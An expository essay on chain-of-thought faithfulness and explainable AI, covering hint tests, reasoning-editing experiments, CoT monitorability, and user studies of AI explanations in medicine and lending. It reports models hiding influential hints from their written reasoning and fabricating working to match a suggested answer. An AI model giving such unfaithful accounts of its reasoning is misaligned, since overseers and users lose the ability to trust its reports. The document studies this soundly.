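Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) compares a model's justification for an answer with the method it used internally. The researchers used an attribution graph, which traces how features lead to an answer, to see how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimated the sum as roughly 92. The other found only that the last digit was 5, using a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Combining the two results gives 95.

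When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but the graph showed no sign of it. Anthropic suggests the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing sums. If so, the model's explanation would be the same whatever method it used, like the reasons Ehsan's translator gave for the frog's moves.

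Working written before the answer can mislead in the same way. In another example, the model had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't easily calculate, and multiply it by 5. The prompt mentioned that a person had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The graph showed the model dividing 4 by 5 and presenting the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its working to arrive at the new one. When the problem required the square root of 64 instead, the model wrote 8 whatever answer the person suggested, and the graph showed that it had computed the root.

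These findings come from a few prompts on one model, and a graph takes hours to interpret even for a prompt of tens of words. Most researchers therefore use tests that need only the text.

### The hint test

The hint test has four steps.

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is C".
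3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the working mentions the hint.

The result is a rate:

faithfulness rate = (switched answers whose working mentions the hint) / (all switched answers)

If a hint changes 200 of a model's answers and the model's written reasoning mentions the hint in 50 of those cases, the reasoning mentions the hint 25% of the time. A hospital could run the same test on a model that reads X-rays by adding the word "PORTABLE" to the images. If the diagnosis changed and the written reasoning discussed only the lungs, the model would fail the test.

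Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes the two studies that made this test well known. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models hints, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers or an answer attributed to an authority. The hints changed the models' answers, but the explanations didn't mention them. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers tested reasoning models, which have extra training in writing long working before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The working that left out the hint tended to be longer than the working that mentioned it, so length is not a sign that the account is complete.

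Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions, and collected 10,276 switched answers. The overall rate of mentioning the hint was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size was almost unrelated to the rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice what Anthropic had found. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his standard for a mention was looser, and that the model may have changed in the meantime. A rate from one version of the test is therefore a poor guide to the rate from another.

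The rate also depends on how the text is checked. Young's main method used a language model to judge whether the working relied on the hint to reach the answer. His second method first searched for telltale words such as "professor", counted any match as a mention of the hint, and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of language models. He compared the two methods but did not check either against human labels.

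| What the hint claims | Rate, main judge | Rate, word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's data tags list it as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained it from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

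The gap is most revealing for the professor hint, because models nearly always mentioned the professor, but in many of those cases the judge thought their written reasoning relied on other grounds. A reader would know that the model had seen the hint but not that the hint had decided its answer.

Users of reasoning models often see only the final response. By a rough keyword count, the working mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases, and the final response did in 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young takes this as evidence that models suppress what they recognised in the working. But his prompt asked them to select exactly one answer, so the final responses may omit the hint only because they are short.

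Reasoning models seem to be easier to monitor than ordinary chat models. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* compares the two on monitorability, roughly how well someone can tell from a model's written reasoning what influenced its answer. With the professor hint, the reasoning model QwQ 32B scored 81.7%, compared with 43.9% for Qwen 2.5 72B, a larger chat model from the same company.

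### What a missing mention proves

No short text could describe everything that happens in a network with billions of weights. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test therefore counts incomplete working as unfaithful. They first ran the test on three small models and got the usual poor result, with at least 80% of switched answers counted as unfaithful. They then applied other tests to the same cases. In one, they replaced the whole working with three dots to see whether the answer changed. It changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. In those cases, the working had affected the answer even though it left out the hint.

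This is a fair criticism of the claim that such working has no effect on the answer, but it doesn't show that the working is a good explanation. In the cosine example, the written 0.8 leads to the answer 4, but nobody could tell from the text that the 0.8 came from the person's suggestion.

Zaman and Srivastava also generated many versions of the model's written reasoning for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k versions mentions the hint. For one model and the professor hint, this chance was close to 0.9 with 16 versions. They take the increase with more versions as a sign that the model could have mentioned the hint but often left it out. But if each version has only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance for 16 versions is 1 − 0.87^16 = 0.89, and a user who reads a single version will still see no mention of the hint 87% of the time. When the hint was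 in data tags or in black squares beside the options, extra versions made little difference, which by their reasoning suggests real unfaithfulness.

For a person deciding whether to trust an answer, an omitted cause can be as harmful as a false one.

### Cutting and altering the working

Other tests measure whether the answer depends on the working at all. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, made four kinds of change:

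- They cut the working off after each sentence and asked for the answer. If it was already the final answer, the remaining sentences had made no difference to it.
- They put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
- They replaced the working with dots, in case the model benefited only from having more time to calculate.
- They reworded it, in case the model had stored information in its exact phrasing.

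In one question, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owned at least four. The model had to work out what share of the whole population owned at least four. In its original working, it multiplied 0.3 by 0.24 and got 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in that working, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%, so it had evidently used the written numbers.

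The effect of the working on the final answer varied greatly between tasks. On algebra problems, the working changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions it did so less than 10% of the time, and on the easiest set the model got 96% right with or without it. Replacing the working with dots brought no improvement, and rewording it made little difference, so where the working helped, it seems to have helped through its ordinary meaning. On most tasks, larger and more capable models depended less on their working.

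Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, used more than 20,000 altered chains of thought to test how a problem's difficulty affects whether an error in the reasoning changes the answer. They took reasoning that had led to a correct answer, corrupted one step, and made the model continue. For Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, the error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on harder reasoning problems. The mathematics problems had been given different kinds of error from the others, so they also compared the same kind of error on school mathematics and a hard arithmetic task. A wrong number carried through in 64.5% of cases on the hard task, about 16 times the rate on school mathematics.

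This creates a problem for anyone who wants to oversee a model by reading its written reasoning. On easy questions the text may have little to do with the answer, and on hard ones the model may follow a bad step to a wrong answer before anyone notices. Jia and Mu also point out that they measured only whether the text affects the answer, not whether it describes the calculation that produced the answer.

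In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They used probes, small classifiers that predict a model's final answer from its activations. On easy factual questions, a probe could identify the answer long before the written reasoning revealed it. Stopping the model once the probe was confident shortened its text by up to 80% with similar accuracy, but only by up to 30% on graduate-level science questions. The written reasoning wasn't all for show, though, since passages where the model seemed to change its mind appeared almost only in responses where the probes also showed a large shift in their predictions.

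Editing a model's written reasoning may exaggerate how much the model relies on it. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) compared text editing with activation patching on chains of made-up facts. Suppose Blick's owner is Tavo and Tavo's neighbour is Remm. When asked for the neighbour of Blick's owner, the model writes "Tavo" and then answers "Remm". To patch the activations, the researchers ran the model again with a different owner, copied the activations for that owner's name into the first run at the point where the model had written "Tavo", and checked whether the answer changed to the other owner's neighbour.

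For Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, patching produced the predicted answer for 76.9% of steps, while editing the written name did so for 88.2%. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how faithful the steps are. Patching probably misses some real influence, though, because even patching the original fact in the prompt worked only 83% of the time. Qwen3-4B relied on its steps to about the same degree however long the chain was. For an even smaller model, the share of steps that mattered fell from 68.4% in two-step problems to 29.7% in six-step ones, whereas Jia and Mu's results would suggest that it rises with difficulty.

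The layout of the written reasoning is another source of error. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that when the reasoning ends with a line such as "The answer is X", models tend to copy that line instead of deriving the answer from the steps. A test that changes the last line may therefore measure copying rather than whether the model relies on the steps.

### Tasks that need written working

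A model can easily use a professor's opinion without writing anything down, so the opinion's absence from its written reasoning isn't very surprising. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (August 2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested what happens when a model can use a clue only by working it out.

The researchers chose mathematics problems that a model had failed ten times out of ten. The answers were whole numbers and the problems were not multiple choice, so guessing was impractical. They then added one of 131 clues. In one, two colleagues discuss a riddle by email. A donkey eats 3 inches from the end of a piece of pasta and leaves 8 inches, so the piece was 11 inches long. According to the email, the answer to the main problem is 4 more than the riddle's, so it is 15. If the model then answered the main problem correctly, it had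 almost certainly used the clue.

METR asked each model to solve the clues without written working, to find out which clues required it. For clues that a model almost never solved this way, METR examined 21,272 runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B. In just three of these runs, the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue.

This standard is more lenient than the hint test's. METR gives the example of working in which a model says it learned in a dream to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The working passes because it includes the steps, even though the dream is invented. When METR required the working to mention the clue, the models weren't reliably faithful even with complex clues. METR also used an unusual prompt to get the models to use the clues, and recognised that this might have led them to mention the clues more often.

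METR then gave the written reasoning to a second language model, which did not see the clue and judged whether the first model had used one. The second model caught 99.3% of the runs with a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs without one. It still caught 99% when the clue was easy enough to use without any written reasoning, perhaps because a correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious when the text contains no real solution. So a reader can sometimes detect an influence that the text never mentions.

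If one run in a hundred used a clue, the detector would correctly flag 99 out of 10,000 runs and wrongly flag about 376. A person would have far fewer runs to read, but most of them would be false alarms.

### Training models to describe themselves

Ordinary training does little to reward true self-description, so researchers have tried rewarding it directly. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used existing interpretability methods to supply the correct answers. They trained models to describe what a feature represents, how internal activations affect one another, and how much particular words in the input influence the output. In the hint test, models often fail to mention this last kind of influence in their working.

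After training on tens of thousands of examples, the models had some success with new questions. A model trained to explain itself generally did better than a different model trained to explain it, even when the other model was much more capable. This suggests that the self-explaining models used some access to their own calculations. But, like SAEVerbalizer, they could learn any mistakes in the answers they were trained on.

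Other researchers have tested whether models can introspect, or notice their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), they told a model that they might insert a "thought" into its activations, inserted the pattern for a concept in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything. In one trial, they inserted the pattern for text in capital letters, and Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported an injected thought, then identified it. The speed matters because a model that had already written about shouting could have inferred the concept from its own text.

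Claude Opus 4.1 managed this only some of the time, and the other models that could do it succeeded less often. The paper also warns that some details in the reports, such as calling the thought "overly intense", may be embellishments. A report can therefore identify the right concept but get other details wrong, and a user would have no way to tell which parts are accurate.

A model could appear to introspect by claiming to notice a thought in every trial. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) guards against this by leaving the activations unchanged in half the trials and tells the model about this split. A model that always claimed to notice a thought would be wrong in that half. A report counts as introspection only if it also names the right concept or one close to it.

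Noticing a planted concept is much simpler than explaining an answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, its features for the last digit helped produce the answer, but the model described a different method when justifying it.

### Monitorability in 2026

The hint test has become harder to run on some models because they often ignore the hints. METR found that, without special prompting, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the hints more than 85% of the time, and noted that Anthropic had similar trouble with Claude Opus 4. Ignoring hints makes a model harder to mislead, but it also leaves researchers with few switched answers from which to calculate a rate.

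*CRoS* (2026) reports that some training rewards make written reasoning less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that monitorability was lower in GPT-6 Astra than in the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's reassuring figures come from models released in 2025 or before, so a developer who wants to rely on a newer model's written reasoning would have to rerun the tests on that model, using the kind of task it will do.

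## Do people decide better when they see an explanation?

A radiologist who cannot retrain a network or change its calculation can still decide what to do with its output. For her, control means keeping the network's right answers and overriding its wrong ones. An explanation might help her tell them apart, but it might also make her follow the network more often, including when it is wrong (overreliance).

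Researchers who propose explanation methods rarely test them on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database of academic papers and found 18,254 on explainable AI. Only 253 had a title or abstract that mentioned something like a user test or human feedback. The researchers read those papers, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 had tested an explanation on people, which is 0.7% of the total. (MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans*, a news item about the paper, gives the number as 126.)

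The true share is probably higher, because a keyword search misses user studies that the title and abstract leave out or describe in other words. Suh and colleagues cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which about one in five had tested a method on users. But many of the tests that Suh and colleagues found were weak. Some researchers only asked people whether they thought a method was explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse one. Such tests measure whether an explanation is plausible. Thirteen of the papers did not report how many people took part.

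### Why higher accuracy is weak evidence of control

Suppose a task has two possible answers and a network is right in a share p of cases. People give the same answer as the network in a share a of the cases where it is right, and in a share b of the cases where it is wrong. Their accuracy is

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

Suppose a network that answers yes-or-no questions is right 80% of the time, and people accept 80% of its right answers and reject 50% of its wrong ones. People are then right 0.64 + 0.10 = 74% of the time. If an explanation makes them agree with the network 10 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong, their accuracy rises to 0.72 + 0.08 = 80%, although they have become no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. If the network were right only 40% of the time, the same explanation would lower their accuracy from 62% to 60%.

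Someone who always agreed with the better network would also be right 80% of the time, but would have no control over the outcome. An experiment on control therefore has to report how often people agree with the machine when it is right and how often they agree when it is wrong. An explanation that improves control should increase agreement more when the machine is right, or reduce it more when the machine is wrong.

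### The average effect of explanations

Most experiments report only overall accuracy. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 of them from 27 articles. Each experiment compared separate groups of people on a task such as sorting cases into categories. Some people saw a machine's answer with an explanation, and others saw the answer alone or had no help. Because the tasks differ, Haag measured each effect in standard deviations:

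effect = (average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy without) / standard deviation of people's accuracy

People who saw a machine's answer with an explanation did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, across 4,589 participants. But they did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who saw the answer alone, across 7,706 participants. If accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the explanation would add less than one point. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the machine's answer.

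Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning weaknesses in its design or reporting that could distort the result, such as an unclear method of assigning people to groups. Adding explanations had an effect of 0.28 in studies at high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those at low risk. The last figure was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.14), so the low-risk studies are compatible with a small benefit or with none.

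The effect did not differ significantly among the three kinds of explanation. It was 0.11 for attributions, 0.07 for similar examples, and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which describe a change to the input that would alter the output. Only the effect of attributions was significantly different from zero.

Haag suggests that an explanation has to suit the task. He cites an experiment by Herm on medical images, in which people performed better and reported less mental effort when they saw which parts of an image had mattered than when they saw more complicated explanations. But Bauer and colleagues found that similar explanations in an investment task changed how people weighed information and sometimes made their decisions worse.

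*Are model explanations useful in practice* (AIhub, 2023) reports a similar lack of benefit outside the laboratory. The researchers worked with specialists in online fraud and in matching papers to reviewers, and concluded that existing explanation methods were not useful for making decisions.

An average effect near zero could mean that people ignore explanations, or that explanations help when the machine is right and do harm when it is wrong. To tell which, researchers have to analyze the machine's correct and incorrect decisions separately.

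### Lay people judging moles

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested this with 623 people who had no medical background. Each person looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The researchers chose the photographs so that their classifier was right about ten of the 12. The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, according to Digital Health Insights (2026).

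The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four kinds of help. One group saw only the classifier's prediction and confidence. The other groups also saw either a Grad-CAM heat map, three similar photographs, or a written explanation. Within each group, some people gave their own answer before seeing the help, and the rest saw the help first.

The researchers produced the explanations by sending the classifier's diagnosis to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images, and asking for reasons. GPT-4V had no information about the classifier's internal calculation, so it could describe that calculation accurately only by luck. When the classifier was wrong, the researchers were in effect asking GPT-4V to argue for a false diagnosis. In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation mentioned that the mole's two halves did not match.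 Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, so a lay person had little reason to doubt the explanation.

Average accuracy rose from 69.7% without help to 75.8% with it. The table shows the change for each kind of help, in percentage points.

| Help | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
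| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The kinds of help that improved accuracy more when the classifier was right also reduced it more when the classifier was wrong. Because there were only two possible answers, these changes also measure how much more often people agreed with the classifier. Compared with showing the prediction alone, adding the written explanation raised agreement by 4.8 points when the classifier was right (13.4 − 8.6) and by 6.5 points when it was wrong (21.1 − 14.6). People therefore scored better overall but became, if anything, slightly worse at telling the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones.

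Their overall score improved because the classifier was right so often. If it were right in a share p of cases, and the effects in the table stayed the same, the changes in accuracy would be

written explanation: 13.4p − 21.1(1 − p)

bare prediction: 8.6p − 14.6(1 − p)

With p = 10/12, these come to 7.7 and 4.7 points, close to the measured results. The written explanation is better than no help only when the classifier's accuracy is above about 61%, and the bare prediction only when it is above about 63%. The two are equal at p = 6.5/11.3, or about 58%, where both reduce people's accuracy by about 1.3 points. Below that, people would do better with the bare prediction than with the explanation, and best with no help.

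These thresholds are rough. People might notice that a poor classifier makes many mistakes and stop following it, which would change the effects. The estimates are also uncertain. Xu and colleagues found that when the classifier went from right to wrong, accuracy fell significantly further with the text than with the bare prediction, but they found no significant difference in overall accuracy between the four kinds of help. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equal, although missing a melanoma is far worse than worrying about a harmless mole. Most of the improvement came from recognising harmless moles.

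The quality of the written explanations did not seem to matter much to lay people. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the classifier was right, people gained more from the written explanations than from heat maps or similar photographs, most clearly when the dermatologists had rated those explanations poor. When the classifier was wrong, the text also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe), Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, attributes the overall improvement to people relying more on a classifier that happened to be very good.

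### Physicians on a harder task

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, who had to name the disease in each photograph without a list of options. Their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without AI help, and this help raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the bare prediction and 17.7 points with the written explanation, but the difference between these gains was not statistically significant.

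Wrong predictions hardly affected the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation came with them. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, arguing that a physician uses the explanation to check a diagnosis they already have in mind, whereas a lay person uses it to form an opinion. But the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not fall much. Even if they had replaced every wrong diagnosis of their own with the classifier's wrong diagnosis, the accuracy figures would not have changed.

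A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is more informative, because the students relied on the classifier more than the physicians did. The students also included more "deferential" participants, defined as people who were never right when the classifier was wrong. However, because the task was so difficult, this count includes people who did not know the disease and gave a wrong answer of their own. Including these people partly explains why the deferential participants were less accurate before they received any help.

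The written explanations did have one benefit for physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy better with the text (a correlation of 0.49) than without any help (0.08). A physician who recognizes when she might be wrong can ask a colleague. This could improve care even if her first diagnosis is no more accurate, though the experiment did not test that.

### Radiologists reading a chain of thought

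An experiment with radiologists found a clearer advantage for written reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 radiologists in the United States to type a diagnosis for each of 20 cases, based on a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without help. The others received advice from the language model GPT-4 as a plain answer, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a chain of thought that led to one diagnosis.

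The radiologists who saw the chain of thought were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without help, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw the plain answer. The confidence interval for the 7.2-point difference is wide, from 0.3 to 14.2 points, partly because each of these groups had only about two dozen people.

The comparison also mixes the effect of the explanations with the effect of more accurate advice. Asking GPT-4 for a chain of thought changed its diagnoses, and it was right in 80% of cases, compared with 75% for the plain answer, a difference of one case out of 20. If every radiologist got that case right with correct advice and wrong with incorrect advice, it would account for 5 of the 7.2 points.

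Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this difference in two ways. First, they looked only at cases where the diagnosis and the explanation were correct in all three kinds of advice, or incorrect in all three. In those cases, the chain-of-thought group was right 94.0% of the time and the plain-answer group 89.6%, which was not a significant difference. They point out that this approach discards the cases where advice could have made the most difference. Second, they ran a regression on all the cases, controlling for whether the advice was correct. The odds of a right diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with the chain of thought as with the plain answer. The evidence for a benefit from the reasoning itself is therefore mixed.

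Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists notice mistakes. Their data support this in the comparison between the chain of thought and the list of five diagnoses. When GPT-4's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the list adopted that diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong, compared with 30% for those who saw the chain of thought. A list may make people feel that it covers every possibility.

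Radiologists who saw only GPT-4's plain answer adopted wrong diagnoses in 25% to 31% of cases, about the same as with the chain of thought. The chain of thought made more difference when GPT-4 was right. When the diagnosis was right but the explanation contained an error, radiologists adopted the diagnosis 94% of the time with the chain of thought and 81% with the plain answer. These two percentages come from partly different cases, and the plain answers often included a sentence or two of explanation. If radiologists had been checking the reasoning closely, errors in it should have made them more doubtful.

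GPT-4 on its own was more accurate than any of the groups, so radiologists could have scored higher by agreeing with it more often. In the mole experiment, too, the classifier alone classified 83.3% of the photographs correctly, while people with its help got 75.8% right. In experiments like these, anything that makes people more willing to agree with the machine will tend to raise accuracy.

A chain of thought may also be an inaccurate account of how the model reached its diagnosis. A radiologist can check whether each step is medically sound, but she can't learn from that check whether the model relied on the step.

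### When the evidence comes with a citation

Citations to medical sources should be easier to check than claims about a model's reasoning. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and answers questions with links to its sources. They tested it on 46 physicians in dermatology, who answered 16 questions each. For each question, the physicians gave their own answer, saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and then kept or changed their own.

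Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Chanda and colleagues measured control by looking at the two situations in which following the advice would change the result.

| Physician's view of the sources | Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
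| None supported it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians were sensible to pay attention to the sources. When most of those who rated a question thought a source supported CORA's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases.

Every physician in this experiment saw sources, so we can't tell how they would have decided without them. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read the sources more generously, and 23 cases is a small number. Still, physicians answering questions in their own field, with the source in front of them, often replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

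### Persuasive reasons for rejecting an idea

Many decisions can't be checked later against a biopsy or an answer key. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025) describes a field experiment on such decisions, in which 72 experts and 156 other screeners judged 48 proposals for a competition on global health. Some screeners worked alone, some received a recommendation from GPT-4 without an explanation, and some received the recommendation with a written rationale.

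Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports on a newer analysis of what appears to be the same experiment, since it also had 228 evaluators. Recommendations without an explanation improved the evaluators' decisions. Adding an explanation made evaluators follow the recommendations more often but did not improve their decisions. The effect was strongest for recommendations to reject a proposal, and it led evaluators to turn down ideas that an independent expert panel would have advanced. According to the researchers, people relied on the persuasive text instead of checking the proposal themselves.

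The expert panel's verdict is only an opinion about which ideas were promising, so a "wrong" rejection here is one the panel disagreed with. Wrong rejections are also hard to discover, because an organisation may never learn that an idea it rejected was good, whereas it will eventually find out if it funds a bad one.

### Reasons that people would rather not see

People sometimes override a machine because they object to its reasons, even if its prediction is accurate. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants act as lenders, using an AI's predictions of which borrowers would fail to repay. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or borrowers who were not white, participants were more likely to override the recommendation that would have earned the most money. A prediction alone could not have prompted that decision, so the explanations gave participants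 a kind of control that the accuracy figures in other experiments do not measure.

When participants' bonuses depended on whether borrowers repaid, they asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations. Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance, partly because participants avoided the explanations less when these contained only financial reasons or hid the borrowers' demographics. If a bank pays its staff by results, few of them might therefore open the explanations it provides.

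In a second experiment, Chan found that participants undervalued explanations that would have improved their decisions by complementing what they already knew. Such explanations may be the most useful kind. For example, a radiologist who knows that a patient has an old, harmless lung scar can discount a high pneumonia score if a faithful explanation traces it to the scar. Without the explanation, she could not tell whether the scar had raised the score.

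### Predicting the network's mistakes

To override a network only when it is wrong, a person must be able to predict its mistakes to some extent. Haag's meta-analysis cannot directly show whether explanations help people do this, because he excluded studies that asked people to predict a model's output. His citation search alone found 15 such reports.

The mole experiment indirectly tested whether heat maps help people recognise a classifier's mistakes. If they do, the heat-map group should have lost less accuracy than the bare-prediction group on the two photographs that the classifier got wrong. It lost 15.3 points, compared with 14.6 for the bare-prediction group. The difference is tiny, and there is no sign that the maps helped. Haag also cites an experiment by Carton, Mei and Resnick in which explanations based on the input did not help people detect the mistakes of a classifier for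 toxic online comments.

This is not surprising when people see each map only once. A map can show a bright patch on the edge of a mole without showing whether the classifier tends to be right when it relies on the edge. A radiologist who sees a bright patch over the word "PORTABLE" may suspect that something is wrong, but she does not know how much the word raised the score or how often such scores are wrong. If the bright patch is over the lung, she may trust a prediction that is just as unreliable. To interpret the maps correctly, she would need to see many of them with the true diagnoses.

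### Expertise, deciding first and feedback

Expertise seems to protect people somewhat against wrong advice, but it is not enough. The medical students in the study by Xu and colleagues relied on the classifier more than the physicians did. But many dermatology physicians believed CORA's wrong answers when a source seemed to support them.

Xu and colleagues recommend that people commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. When physicians saw the written explanations before they answered, the share of deferential participants rose by 19 percentage points. Showing lay people help first raised the share by an average of 8.4 points, which was not significant. But the order made no significant difference to final accuracy in either group. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis,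 but made little difference afterwards. People who have already decided may be harder to mislead because they are harder to persuade, even of a right answer. Deciding first also did not prevent the mistakes with CORA, where all the physicians had written down their own answer before they saw its advice.

Feedback may be more promising. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026), Berger, Burton and colleagues re-analysed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. They measured synergy, which is how much better people and a machine do together than the better of the two does alone. Synergy would be negative for the lay people in the mole experiment, because the classifier improved their accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8% but would have scored 83.3% without them.

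Vaccaro and colleagues found negative synergy on average across the 74 studies, and explanations did not change that. Berger and colleagues separated the studies by whether people learned the correct answer after each case. With explanations but no feedback, synergy was −0.31 standard deviations (95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, it was 0.30, but the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

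A plausible reason is that feedback lets people learn which explanations tend to accompany mistakes. Suppose a radiologist learns the true diagnosis after each of 50 X-rays. If the explanations for most of the false alarms highlighted a scanner label, she can start to discount scores with that kind of explanation. Without feedback, she could rely only on her intuition about which explanations look sensible.

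The evidence for feedback is limited. Only ten of the 74 studies gave any, and the estimate for feedback with explanations comes from 24 results, compared with 148 for explanations alone. None of the studies randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so another difference between the studies could explain the apparent effect. In three studies with data on every trial, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to agree with a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals.

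The shortage of feedback also limits what the other experiments can show. The typical study in the collection had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice or feedback. Berger and colleagues cite Hullman and colleagues, who argue that many such experiments give participants too little information for even a perfectly rational person to work out the correct response. Poor results under those conditions do not prove that a radiologist who used the same network for years would learn nothing from its explanations.

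A radiologist would learn the network's pattern of mistakes only if she found out when it had been wrong. But a later scan or laboratory test may settle the diagnosis weeks after she has read the X-ray, and the result may go to another doctor. A hospital could give radiologists practice on old X-rays with confirmed diagnoses, showing them the network's score and explanation before the diagnosis. It would have to repeat the practice whenever the developer retrained the network, because its mistakes might change.

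## Can explanations help people change what a network learns?

A radiologist who learns to discount scores based on a scanner label can get better results from a network that still uses the label as a shortcut. The developer can go further and retrain the network. An explanation gives the developer control over what the network learns only if it reveals the shortcut, someone recognises it as a shortcut, and the retraining uses that judgement. The retrained network must also do better on data where the shortcut fails, because a shortcut can disappear from a network's explanations while the network still uses it.

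### Finding a shortcut nobody suspected

Researchers often call a network that relies on a shortcut a "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was responding to his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he didn't see a face.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found a shortcut in a public collection of 9,963 photographs. They examined an older kind of image classifier, not a neural network, using heat maps that divide the output score among the pixels. For some horse photographs, the map was brightest in the lower left corner, over a small line of text giving the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed. Cutting out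 the tag greatly lowered the classifier's score for "horse". When the researchers pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

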